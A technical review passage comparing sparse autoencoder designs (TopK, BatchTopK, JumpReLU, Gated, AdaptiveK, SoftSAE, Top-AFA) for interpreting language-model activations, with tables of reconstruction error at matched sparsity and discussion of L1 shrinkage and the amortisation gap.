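Bussmann and colleagues compared the designs on the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to, in two models. They trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, and of 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They set k to 16, 32 or 64 and trained every SAE on a billion tokens.

On GPT-2 Small with 32 active latents per token (k = 32), BatchTopK had lower normalised error than TopK and a smaller increase in language-model loss at most dictionary sizes. With a dictionary of 12,288 latents, it also did better at each k, and the Gemma results were consistent with this. Bussmann and colleagues show these gains in charts but do not state their size.

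The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and increased language-model loss less. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every k but increased the loss less only at k = 16. So at k = 32 and 64, the SAE that reconstructed more accurately did not preserve the model's predictions better. The JumpReLU SAEs might have improved with more training, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained theirs on eight times as many tokens.

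With BatchTopK, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The lowest counts came from the marker that opens every sequence, whose activation carries little information because no text precedes it. The distribution of counts in Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice SAEs also had a second peak, though these SAEs still used about ten latents on the marker.

Any latents that BatchTopK saves on the marker are too few to explain much of its gain. The sequences were up to 128 tokens long. In a full-length sequence, if the marker took one latent instead of 32, the other 127 tokens would have 31 more to share, about a quarter of a latent each. Any sizeable gain must therefore come from differences among ordinary tokens.

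Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed such markers from their measurements. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. At the same L0, JumpReLU matched TopK or did slightly better, and it beat Gated SAEs throughout. But JumpReLU also differs from TopK in its loss and in having a threshold for each latent, so even a clear advantage would not isolate the effect of fixing k.

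Ayonrinde's comparison has a similar weakness. He trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and found that Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both recovered more of the language-model loss than TopK at the same L0. He too gives the result as a chart. His SAEs also had fewer dead latents because of the extra loss or the column limits, and an SAE with more working latents should reconstruct better even if its count never varied. The training runs were also short, at 10,000 steps of 1,536 tokens, or about 15 million tokens. The comparison between BatchTopK and TopK is cleaner because they use the same extra loss and differ only in the selection rule.

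### The size of the gain

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, repeated that comparison on GPT-2 with 12,288 latents, and published the numbers. At layer 6 the normalised errors were:

| L0 | TopK | BatchTopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0649 | 0.0628 | 3.2% |
| 64 | 0.0513 | 0.0495 | 3.5% |
| 128 | 0.0392 | 0.0369 | 5.9% |

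BatchTopK has slightly lower error in every row. For comparison, doubling L0 from 32 to 64 cuts the TopK error by 21%. If we interpolate between the rows on a logarithmic scale, a TopK SAE would need about 36 active latents to match BatchTopK with 32, and about 71 to match it with 64. At this layer, then, a fixed k wastes roughly a tenth of the active latents, and the remaining error has other causes.

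These figures are the best available measure of how much a fixed k worsens reconstruction, as long as the two SAEs actually have the same L0. Each SAE trains under its own rule, so the difference also includes any gain from the dictionary adapting to that rule. Including this gain is reasonable because anyone choosing between the designs would get both effects.

Matching L0 matters because the gain is small. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the measured L0 of BatchTopK SAEs trained at k = 20 on CLIP, a model of images and text. At one layer, it ranged from 19.4 to 22.9 depending on dictionary width, and the highest value was 14.5% above the target. A drift of that size could by itself produce the full advantage of BatchTopK on GPT-2, which was equivalent to about 11% more latents. The L0 of a TopK SAE can only fall below its target,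 which would also favor BatchTopK in a comparison at the same k.

Normalised error can also make a gain look smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the activation variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly and explained 99.6% of the variance overall, but left about 14% of the variance outside it unexplained. If two SAEs both reconstruct the dominant direction well, the ratio of their errors is still a fair comparison, because nearly all their error lies outside that direction. The absolute gap between their scores, however, would understate the gap in variance explained outside that direction by a factor of about 33.

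Differences of 3 to 6% should also be checked with repeated runs, because two SAEs of the same design can differ just because they started from different random seeds. Delisle and Tan trained both TopK and BatchTopK with five seeds on several language models, at a measured L0 near 64. However, they compared the two designs by how often the most important latents reappear from one seed to another, so their comparison doesn't show which design has the lower error.

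### A comparison on satellite data

The comparison with the most careful matching comes from outside language models. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera, in which a list of 64 or 128 numbers summarises a year of satellite observations of one ten-metre pixel. They trained three designs at k = 8, 16 and 32 with three seeds each. One was an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, adjusted during training until its L0 matched k. The others were BatchTopK and a Matryoshka version of it, which must also reconstruct the input from the first fifth of its latents alone. At k = 16, with 1,024 latents, the results were:

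| SAE | AlphaEarth L0 | AlphaEarth FVE | Tessera L0 | Tessera FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 16.3 | 0.934 | 16.5 | 0.828 |
| BatchTopK | 16.1 | 0.973 | 16.3 | 0.919 |
| Matryoshka | 16.0 | 0.970 | 16.0 | 0.914 |

The standard deviation of FVE across seeds was at most 0.007. BatchTopK differs from the L1 design by far more than that, but not from Matryoshka. On AlphaEarth, BatchTopK left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, and the L1 design left 6.6%.

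Shrinkage is a likelier cause of this gap than the adaptive count. In Benson and colleagues' example images, the L1 reconstructions had the same patterns as the originals but were fainter. An SAE with an L1 penalty also lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and Benson and colleagues did not train a TopK SAE for comparison.

A small synthetic experiment supports this reading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares TopK and L1 SAEs on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, with three seeds per setting. TopK had lower error at every L0 tested, even though it fixes the number of active latents per input and L1 lets that number vary. So a fixed count can give lower error than a varying one if the method that varies the count also uses a penalty that distorts the latent values.

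Benson and colleagues also measured how much of BatchTopK's gain comes from choosing different directions for different inputs while the count stays the same. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they capture. Representing every AlphaEarth pixel with the same first 16 components gave an FVE of 0.70. Letting each pixel use its own 16 largest components raised it to 0.88, which closes about two thirds of the gap to BatchTopK. The remaining third comes from the learned dictionary and the adaptive count, whose effects can't be separated in this experiment. The dictionary clearly matters, because a BatchTopK SAE with fixed random directions reached only 0.775.

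These percentages may not carry over to language models. Sixteen latents is equal to a quarter of the number of dimensions in AlphaEarth (64), while 32 latents is equal to about 4% of the number in GPT-2 (768). On OlmoEarth, an Earth embedding with 768 dimensions, a BatchTopK SAE with 16 latents explained only 65% of the variance.

### Whether the count follows size or complexity

Bussmann and colleagues, like Ayonrinde, describe the adaptive count as giving more latents to complex or difficult inputs. But a global threshold arguably responds to something simpler, the size of the activation. If the threshold is 1.1 and an input has encoder results of 2, 1 and 0.6, one latent is active. If the activation doubles and the biases are negligible, the results become 4, 2 and 1.2, and all three latents are active, although the input contains the same features in the same proportions.

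The reply is that an SAE should behave this way if the aim is to minimise the total squared error. Assuming perpendicular directions again, leaving out the third latent adds 0.36 to the squared error for the original activation and 1.44 for the doubled one, so a spare latent reduces the error more when it is used for the doubled activation. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this through Lagrange multipliers, which here set the minimum reduction in error that makes a latent worth using. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch, as the rule of equal marginal gains requires.

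The reply is weaker when directions overlap, because a latent's value is then only a rough guide to the error it removes. Ayonrinde argues informally that the guide is still reasonable. Decoder directions have length 1, so removing a latent with value 0.1 moves the reconstruction by 0.1 and changes its distance from the activation by at most 0.1. A latent with a small value therefore never matters much to the reconstruction of that input. A latent with a large value can matter, but it may also duplicate what other latents contribute. He notes that JumpReLU avoids part of the problem, because each latent has its own threshold, so latents with different natural scales don't compete directly.

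Researchers can also remove the effect of size by scaling every activation to the same length before training, as Ayonrinde did. The count then depends on how an activation is spread over the dictionary. If the directions are perpendicular and the total length is 1, an input made of 25 equally strong features has 25 values of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.15, all 25 latents are active, compared with one for an input made of a single feature, so the count follows complexity in this case. But an input made of 100 equally strong features has 100 values of 0.1, so none of its latents are active, even though it has the most features. Leaving them off is the right choice for the average error, because each would reduce the squared error by only 0.01.

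## Experiments that predict how many latents each input needs

A threshold sets the number of latents only indirectly, since an input gets however many latents pass it. Three newer designs compute a number k for each input and keep its k largest latent values. They compute k from the difficulty of the text, from a network trained on the reconstruction error, or from the length of the activation. In the one case where published numbers allow a comparison at matched L0, predicting k gives slightly worse reconstruction than fixing it, although their developers present all three designs as improvements on a fixed k.

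### A count based on the difficulty of the text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), in *AdaptiveK*, start from the idea that harder texts need more latents. They split text from the Pile, a large public collection, into passages of 1,024 tokens and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each passage's complexity from 0 to 10. The rating is a weighted average of six scores: density of concepts (25%), vocabulary (20%), sentence structure (20%), specialised knowledge (15%), reasoning (10%) and reliance on outside context (10%).

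In place of these ratings, the SAE uses predictions from a linear probe, which take little compute. The probe computes c = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, where x is the activation at the last token of the passage. It is fitted so that c predicts the rating. Yao and colleagues fitted the probe on 250,000 passages and tested it on 10,000 others. On the small model Pythia-70M, predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.72, so the probe accounts for about half of the variance in the ratings. A small neural network did little better, at 0.74. On Gemma-2-2B, the probe's correlation rose from 0.77 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 22.

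A sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), then converts the predicted rating into a count:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) × σ(s(c/10 − 0.5)).

The default settings are k_min = 20, k_max = 320 and s = 6. A passage with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets 20 + 300 × 0.251 = 95 latents, and one with 6.05 gets 216.

The paper is inconsistent about some of these settings. It gives the steepness s as both 6.0 and 0.6, but its six worked examples all fit 6.0. In an example on Pythia-160M, k rises from 103 to 394. The formula can never give more than k_max, so k_max for that SAE must have been higher than the stated 320. On Gemma-2-2B, k ranged from 96 to 291 over the test passages, which is consistent with a k_max of 320. The paper also describes 80 as the base value at the middle of the sigmoid, but the formula gives 170 there, and k averaged 214 on Gemma-2-2B. AdaptiveK should therefore be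 compared with a TopK SAE that has about 200 active latents, not 80.

A more serious problem is that the rating describes a whole passage, while the SAE reconstructs the activation of a single token. The passages end wherever the 1,024-token limit falls, so the last token of a difficult text may be a comma. Yao and colleagues checked six token positions on Gemma-2-9B, from the 10th to the 1,000th, and found that k stayed between 267 and 290 and reconstruction quality changed little. The method works at other positions, but this doesn't show that it would assign different values of k to a comma and a technical term.

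A text that is hard to read may not need more latents. A plain sentence may combine more features than a difficult one about a single topic. Yao and colleagues plot k against the ratings and find a nearly straight line, but they computed k from a probe's prediction of those ratings, so the line isn't evidence of how many latents the texts need. The reconstruction error can't correct a bad prediction either, because an ordinary TopK passes no gradient back to k. When the probe is unfrozen for the last tenth of training, a penalty keeps it close to its original form.

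### A count learned from the error

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, do without ratings and train the prediction on the reconstruction error. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation and outputs

k̂ = k_max × σ(MLP(x)),

where MLP(x) is the network's raw output. They set k_max to twice the target average, so with a target of 80 no token can have more than 160 latents.

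With an ordinary TopK, moving k̂ from 2.1 to 2.2 would change nothing after rounding, and the network would have no gradient to follow. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore uses a smooth version called Soft Top-K. It multiplies each latent value zᵢ by a weight pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k̂:

z′ᵢ = pᵢ × zᵢ, with p₁ + p₂ + … = k̂.

If four latents have values 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.1 and k̂ is 2, their weights are close to 1, 0, 1 and 0. If k̂ is 2.5, the latent with value 0.4 gets a weight of about 0.5. The error changes smoothly with k̂, so training can raise or lower k̂ for each input.

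On reconstruction alone, k̂ would tend to rise towards its maximum. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the batch average of k̂, written k̄:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/β) ln(1 + e^{β(k̄ − k)}).

The penalty is a softplus, a smooth curve that is almost flat when the average is below the target k and close to a straight, rising line above it. With Stępień and colleagues' settings of λ = 1 and β = 5, its slope is below 0.01 one latent under the target, 0.5 at the target and above 0.99 one latent over it. A penalty with a sharp corner at the target would make gradients unstable there, and the average stays near the target for most of training. Stępień and colleagues found that without the softplus's small penalty below the target, the trained SAEs tended to use more latents than intended. They also add the usual term for reviving dead latents.

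The penalty depends only on the average, so its slope is the same for every input. Below the ceiling, this pushes training towards equal marginal gains across inputs, which is the allocation BatchTopK is meant to produce. BatchTopK infers the allocation from the latent values, while SoftSAE predicts it with a separate network. Stępień and colleagues consider the separate network an advantage because several high values may be redundant, and they call the variation under BatchTopK "largely incidental". Since latent values are only a rough guide when directions overlap, a good predictor could in principle do better than a threshold.

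With soft weights, the SAE can also store information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights, which an ordinary TopK would switch off. At the end of training, Stępień and colleagues therefore freeze the network that predicts k̂, round k̂ to a whole number and switch to an ordinary TopK. This phase takes 10,000 of about 146,000 steps on Gemma-2-2B and 6,000 of 40,000 on CLIP.

Predicting the number of latents slows training. The predicting network's hidden layer is as wide as the dictionary, so it adds about as many weights as the encoder has, and Soft Top-K is slow to compute. Training took about 6 hours on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, and 2 hours on CLIP, compared with 1.5. Stępień and colleagues warn that Soft Top-K becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents, a modest size by current standards. They did not give the simpler designs extra latents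 or training to compensate, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had done so when testing Gated SAEs.

The learned counts do tend to be higher for more complex images. Images with the lowest k̂ mostly show one object on a plain background, often a bird, while those with the highest contain writing or several objects. Blurring part of a complex image, or filling that part in to match the background, lowered k̂ more than covering it with a black rectangle, perhaps because the rectangle adds sharp edges. The paper has no such analysis for BatchTopK, so its counts may follow the same pattern even though no network predicts them.

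### A count based on the activation's length

Lee and colleagues propose a rule called Top-AFA (for approximate feature activation) that needs neither ratings nor a predicting network. Suppose an activation x is a sum of directions dᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ. Then

‖x‖² = Σ fᵢ² + Σ fᵢ fⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the second sum is zero and the list of strengths has the same length as the activation. Top-AFA therefore adds latents in order of size until their combined length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about equal to ‖x‖. For an activation of length 5 and latent values of 4, 3, 1 and 0.5, it keeps two latents, because 16 + 9 = 25. An extra loss term, the squared difference between the two lengths, trains the SAE to make them match.

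Real directions overlap, so the second sum is not zero. Lee and colleagues prove that ‖f‖² lies between ‖x‖²/(1 + ε(h − 1)) and ‖x‖²/(1 − ε(h − 1)), where ε is the largest overlap between two directions and h is the number of latents. For their GPT-2 SAEs, with 12,288 latents and 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that ε is at least 0.035, so ε(h − 1) is at least 429. The lower limit is then at most ‖x‖²/430, and the upper limit no longer applies because its denominator is negative, so the proof barely constrains ‖f‖² at this size. The approximation may still be good on typical inputs, where positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

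The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" shows how the rule can fail. The features had strengths 2 and 1, with a combined length of 2.24, but the activation (2.6, 0.8) has a length of 2.72. To match it, the SAE would have to inflate its values or switch on latents for features that are not there. Overlaps in the other direction shorten the activation. When the three features at 120 degrees cancel out, Top-AFA keeps no latents. Trained dictionaries do have large overlaps. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained SAEs often exceed a limit of √(20 ln h / n), where n is the number of dimensions. For the sizes above, this limit is about 0.5.

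One objection is that L0 could be high, since nothing in the rule limits it. A few strong latents account for much of an activation's length, and making up the last part can take many weak ones. If an activation has length 10 and the remaining latents have values of 0.1, filling a shortfall of 1% in squared length takes 100 more latents. A small mismatch in length could therefore change L0 greatly.

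### Reconstruction at matched L0

Stępień and colleagues published measured L0 and FVE for every SAE they trained, so their results can be compared at matched L0. The table gives the figures for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents. The "vs TopK" columns give the difference from a TopK SAE at the same measured L0, estimated by interpolating between the TopK results on a logarithmic scale. (The top row requires a small extrapolation, because both L0 values are below 20.)

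| Target k | TopK FVE | BatchTopK L0 | BatchTopK FVE | vs TopK | SoftSAE L0 | SoftSAE FVE | vs TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 19.5 | 0.831 | +0.004 | 18.0 | 0.821 | −0.003 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 38.3 | 0.857 | +0.002 | 36.7 | 0.846 | −0.007 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 75.6 | 0.882 | +0.002 | 74.4 | 0.874 | −0.005 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 150.6 | 0.904 | +0.002 | 152.7 | 0.891 | −0.012 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 302.3 | 0.928 | +0.003 | 302.4 | 0.920 | −0.005 |

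At a target of 80 latents, BatchTopK matched TopK's FVE of 0.882 while using only 75.6 latents on average. TopK would reach about 0.880 with that many, so BatchTopK is ahead by about 0.002. SoftSAE used 74.4 latents, for which TopK would reach about 0.879, and is behind by about 0.005. Linear interpolation instead puts BatchTopK ahead by 0.003 and SoftSAE behind by 0.004. TopK would need only about 64 latents to match SoftSAE's FVE.

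These differences are small compared with the effect of L0. Raising k from 20 to 320 increases TopK's FVE by 0.099, dozens of times the gain BatchTopK gets from its adaptive count. At a target of 80, that adaptive count removes about 2% of the remaining error, a little less than the 3 to 6% removed on GPT-2.

Stępień and colleagues report no error bars and round FVE to three decimals, so a gain of 0.002 at any one target could be due to the random seed. The ordering is more convincing because it holds at all five targets, with BatchTopK ahead of TopK and SoftSAE behind it.

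On CLIP, matching L0 changes the results more. At a target L0 of 100, BatchTopK has an FVE of 0.912 and TopK has 0.904, an apparent gain of 0.008. But BatchTopK's measured L0 was 108.3, and TopK would reach about 0.911 at that L0, which leaves a gain of 0.001. SoftSAE has an FVE of 0.906 at a measured L0 of 104.2, so its apparent gain of 0.002 becomes a loss of about 0.002 at matched L0. Across targets from 60 to 220, BatchTopK gains between 0.001 and 0.003 at matched L0, and SoftSAE loses between 0.001 and 0.004.

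Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE as competitive, giving up a negligible amount of accuracy for better features, and do not claim that it reconstructs better than TopK. Their description fits most of these numbers. They also say that SoftSAE slightly outperforms BatchTopK on CLIP, but BatchTopK does better in their results. At a target of 140, BatchTopK has 0.943 at an L0 of 152.8 and SoftSAE has 0.935 at 149.3. BatchTopK's 3.5 extra latents explain only about 0.002 of the gap.

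SoftSAE does worse than BatchTopK even though both are designed to produce the same allocation. The predictor may be inaccurate, the ceiling of twice the target may be too low for some tokens, or the final phase with hard selection may be too short to undo the effects of the soft weights. The experiments don't separate these possible causes.

The claims for AdaptiveK are much stronger. Yao and colleagues trained SAEs on eight language models, from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 and Phi-4, and compared AdaptiveK with seven other designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and Gated SAEs. They report that on all eight models, AdaptiveK had lower error and explained more variance than every other design at equal sparsity. They show the other designs' scores only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The "ten models" in their abstract include BERT and T5, on which they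 tested only AdaptiveK. It explained 66% of the variance on BERT, 97% on T5's encoder and 74% on T5's decoder.

Better allocation of latents cannot explain all of this advantage. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK had lower error than TopK at every k they tried, including 320. But on Gemma-2-2B, AdaptiveK never gave any test passage more than 291 latents, so the TopK SAE with k = 320 had more latents available for every passage. With the same dictionary, its lowest achievable error could not have been higher than AdaptiveK's. If it still did worse, the difference must come from how the two SAEs were trained.

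Because of the cost of the ratings, Yao and colleagues trained on only one activation per passage, 250,000 in all, or about 122 steps in batches of 2,048. Bussmann and colleagues used 4,000 times as many activations. The competing designs were trained on the same 250,000 activations, but the comparison shows only which design learns fastest in 122 steps, and that could depend on details such as the length of the learning-rate warm-up. On Gemma-2-2B, AdaptiveK explained 74% of the variance with an average of 214 latents per input, while Stępień and colleagues' fully trained TopK SAE explained 83% with 20. The two papers used different data, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if the AdaptiveK SAE was far from fully trained.

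Yao and colleagues varied the steepness of the sigmoid on Gemma-2-2B, which is a better test of the idea. A steeper sigmoid gives easy texts fewer latents and hard texts more.

| Steepness | Range of k | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of steepness. But if giving harder texts more latents helped, a wider spread should raise the explained variance, and here it rose by only 0.004 even though the average k also rose, from 188 to 232. In their runs with higher ceilings, doubling the average k added a little under 0.05. At that rate, the increase in average k alone should have added about 0.014, so at an equal average, the wider spread seems to have lowered the explained variance by about 0.01.

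This estimate is rough because it rests on single runs, and the paper reports an explained variance of 0.743 for the default settings in one place and 0.80 in another, a larger gap than doubling the average k produced. The data are too noisy to show that allocating latents by difficulty does harm, but they give no sign that it helps. A direct test would assign the same set of k values to the passages at random and check whether the error rises.

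Lee and colleagues tested Top-AFA on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2. It had the lowest reconstruction error of any SAE they trained at layers 6 and 8, but not at layer 7. They also report that its error at layers 6 and 8 was below the trend that Gao and colleagues had found between error and L0. This is stronger evidence than low error alone, which could result from a high L0, but it is less direct than a comparison with TopK SAEs at the same L0. The gain appeared only when they included the extra loss term with a weight of 1/32. Other weights gave worse results than an ordinary TopK SAE, and Lee and colleagues say they don't know why.

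They also write that with Top-AFA "sparsity and reconstruction are no longer in a trade-off relationship". This claim is too strong, because no selection rule can remove the trade-off. At most, Top-AFA finds a good point on the trade-off curve without a search.

### Benefits besides reconstruction

Much of the case for both Top-AFA and AdaptiveK is that they avoid that search. Yao and colleagues report that training AdaptiveK took about 20% less time than training one SAE of another design. They estimate that the total training time falls more than sixfold, because researchers usually train SAEs at several values of k and AdaptiveK needs one run. But that run gives only one point on the trade-off curve, and k_max largely determines where the point lies. When they raised k_max from 320 to 640, the average k rose from 214 to 415 and the explained variance from 0.743 to 0.789. Researchers still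 have to choose the SAE's sparsity by setting k_max instead of k. Top-AFA does remove k, but its loss weight needs tuning.

Yao and colleagues also claim that AdaptiveK's latents are more interpretable. On a biomedical passage, they activated mainly on technical terms, while those of a TopK SAE with k = 80 also activated on words such as "been" and "groups". By their formula, however, any text with a predicted rating above 2.7 gets more than 80 latents, so AdaptiveK probably used far more latents on this passage than TopK did. They also report low absorption, meaning that specialised latents rarely activate in place of a more general one. But they compare AdaptiveK with published SAEs trained on 2,000 times as many tokens. AdaptiveK trained for only 122 steps and may not have learned the specialised latents that cause absorption.

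The evidence for SoftSAE is stronger because Stępień and colleagues trained all the designs for a long time and at similar L0. The table shows absorption and targeted probe perturbation scores on Gemma-2-2B for these designs, including a Matryoshka SAE. Targeted probe perturbation is high if switching off the ten latents most relevant to one class of text makes a classifier worse at that class without affecting its accuracy on other classes.

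| Measure | Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| | 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.226 |
| | 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| | 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| | 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Probe score (higher is better) | 20 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| | 40 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
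| | 80 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| | 160 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.095 | 0.060 |
| | 320 | 0.174 | 0.062 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

At targets of 40 and above, SoftSAE has less absorption than TopK and BatchTopK, and at 320 it does best of the four designs on both measures. At lower targets it is well behind Matryoshka, and at 80 it has the lowest probe score. On a third measure, which tests whether removing two latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue such as gender, Matryoshka scores highest at every target. SoftSAE comes second at 320, with 0.178 to Matryoshka's 0.210, but at 80 it scores slightly below both TopK and BatchTopK. Stępień and colleagues give no error bars for these scores either, so the result at 320 needs repeating.

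If this result holds up, the adaptive count alone cannot explain it. BatchTopK also lets the count vary, yet at a target of 320 it has more absorption than TopK and about a third of TopK's probe score. SoftSAE differs from BatchTopK in its separate network for predicting k, its ceiling on k and the soft weights it uses in training, any of which could be responsible.

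## Reconstruction error that has other causes than the count

On GPT-2, replacing a fixed k with a batch-wide threshold removed 3 to 6% of the reconstruction error. On Gemma-2-2B, a predicted k did slightly worse than a fixed one. Most of the error at a given L0 must therefore have other causes. Researchers have looked for these causes by changing another part of the SAE, such as the penalty, the encoder or the width, and comparing the results at similar L0.

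### What the L1 penalty costs

Take an SAE with a single latent, whose direction has length 1, and an activation of length a along that direction. With an L1 penalty, the loss for a latent value z is

(a − z)² + λz.

The slope of this loss is −2(a − z) + λ, so the loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the latent settles at 0.5, although a value of 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly at the same L0. If the directions are perpendicular, every active latent shrinks by λ/2 and adds λ²/4 to the squared error. Raising λ to get a sparser SAE makes this shrinkage worse.

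Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with a number γ, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the error. An SAE without shrinkage has a γ of 1. In their L1 SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.88 at an L0 of 28 and 0.77 at an L0 of 10.

The Gated SAE computes two values for each latent from the same encoder direction, with separate scales and biases. The first determines whether the latent is active, and the second sets its magnitude. The L1 penalty applies only to the first. Because the on/off decision passes no gradient, an extra loss trains the first values to reconstruct the activation by themselves. This loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the penalty from distorting the dictionary. In the trained Gated SAEs, γ was close to 1, which indicates little shrinkage.

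The Gated SAE had a much better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality than the L1 SAE. With about 28 active latents (L0), the L1 SAE's reconstructions raised Gemma-7B's loss by 0.49, while the Gated SAE's raised it by 0.25. A Gated SAE with 12 active latents did as well as the L1 SAE with 28.

Shrinkage explains little of this gain. In a control experiment on a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The calculated error from shrinkage is also small. If every reconstruction is 0.88 times its best length, the extra error is (1 − 0.88)², or about 1.4%, of the squared length of the properly scaled reconstruction. The L1 penalty seems to do more harm by making the SAE learn worse directions.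 The L1 SAEs on satellite data may also have learned worse directions, in addition to producing faint reconstructions.

Part of the gap may also come from how L0 counts latents. L1 SAEs tend to have many barely active latents, which raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these latents might narrow the gap between the two designs.

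### What one linear layer cannot compute

An SAE's encoder must find a sparse code in one pass, with one weighted sum per latent followed by a threshold. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no such encoder can find the right code for every input. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the encoder amortises the computation, learning one general solution in advance instead of solving the problem afresh for each input.

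For example, with the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, ReLU recovers a feature exactly when it is active alone. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. The encoder selects the right latents but gives them half their correct values, so the reconstruction is half as long as the activation. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but make any feature active alone twice too strong. The error comes from the encoder, since the same dictionary would reconstruct the activation exactly if both latents were 1.

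The general proof extends this to any dictionary with more directions than dimensions:

1. Suppose the encoder recovers every code with one or two active latents.
2. When latent i alone is active at strength 1, its reading must be 1.
3. When latent j becomes active too, direction j adds its own contribution to reading i. The reading must still be 1, so that contribution must be zero.
4. This holds for every pair, so each encoder direction is perpendicular to all the decoder directions except its own.
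5. That is possible only if the decoder directions are linearly independent, and a space cannot have more independent directions than dimensions.

A threshold doesn't help, because it only removes some readings and leaves the values of the rest unchanged. A bias doesn't help either, because the same bias would have to be correct for every strength.

The proof shows that the gap is above zero but not that it is large. It requires exact recovery of every possible code, and O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier theorems show that simple encoders can succeed on most inputs if the codes are random. A trained encoder may also do worse than its architecture allows. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

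O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They first gave each method the true dictionary and scored it by the correlation between its latent values and the true feature values. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and optimising the code separately for each input scored higher still. When each method had to learn the dictionary as well, sparse coding, which also optimises each code during training, beat the SAE by more than 10% on the same measure, but its reconstruction error at each L0 was only slightly lower. An encoder can therefore get the codes wrong with little effect on reconstruction error.

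O'Neill and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with 16,896 latents on 406 million tokens from layer 9 of GPT-2. The ordinary encoder reached a normalised error of 0.061 at an L0 of 35.7. An encoder with one hidden layer did better on both measures, with an error of 0.055 at an L0 of 31.1. But it had about eleven times as many weights, and they did not test whether a wider ordinary SAE could use the extra compute equally well.

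Researchers can also keep a trained dictionary and replace only the encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a faster variant of orthogonal matching pursuit, because finding the best code exactly is intractable at this size. The gap between the encoder and gradient pursuit was smaller for Gated SAEs than for L1 SAEs, and correcting shrinkage did not fully explain the difference. Limited to 10 active latents, gradient pursuit did better with a dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 than with one trained at about 10. Training at a very low L0 thus seems to produce a worse dictionary, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof that too low an L0 causes feature mixing. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that the barely active latents in L1 SAEs could distort this comparison.

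A more powerful encoder may not be desirable. The language model processes its activations with fairly simple operations, so it may not use a feature that only a long search can find. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave this question open. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many layers of computation, and that a simple encoder may be too restrictive. In an automated test of how well short explanations predict when a latent is active, their hidden-layer encoder had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. But sparse coding, the more powerful method, also scored about 0.6, perhaps because they had not tuned it well.

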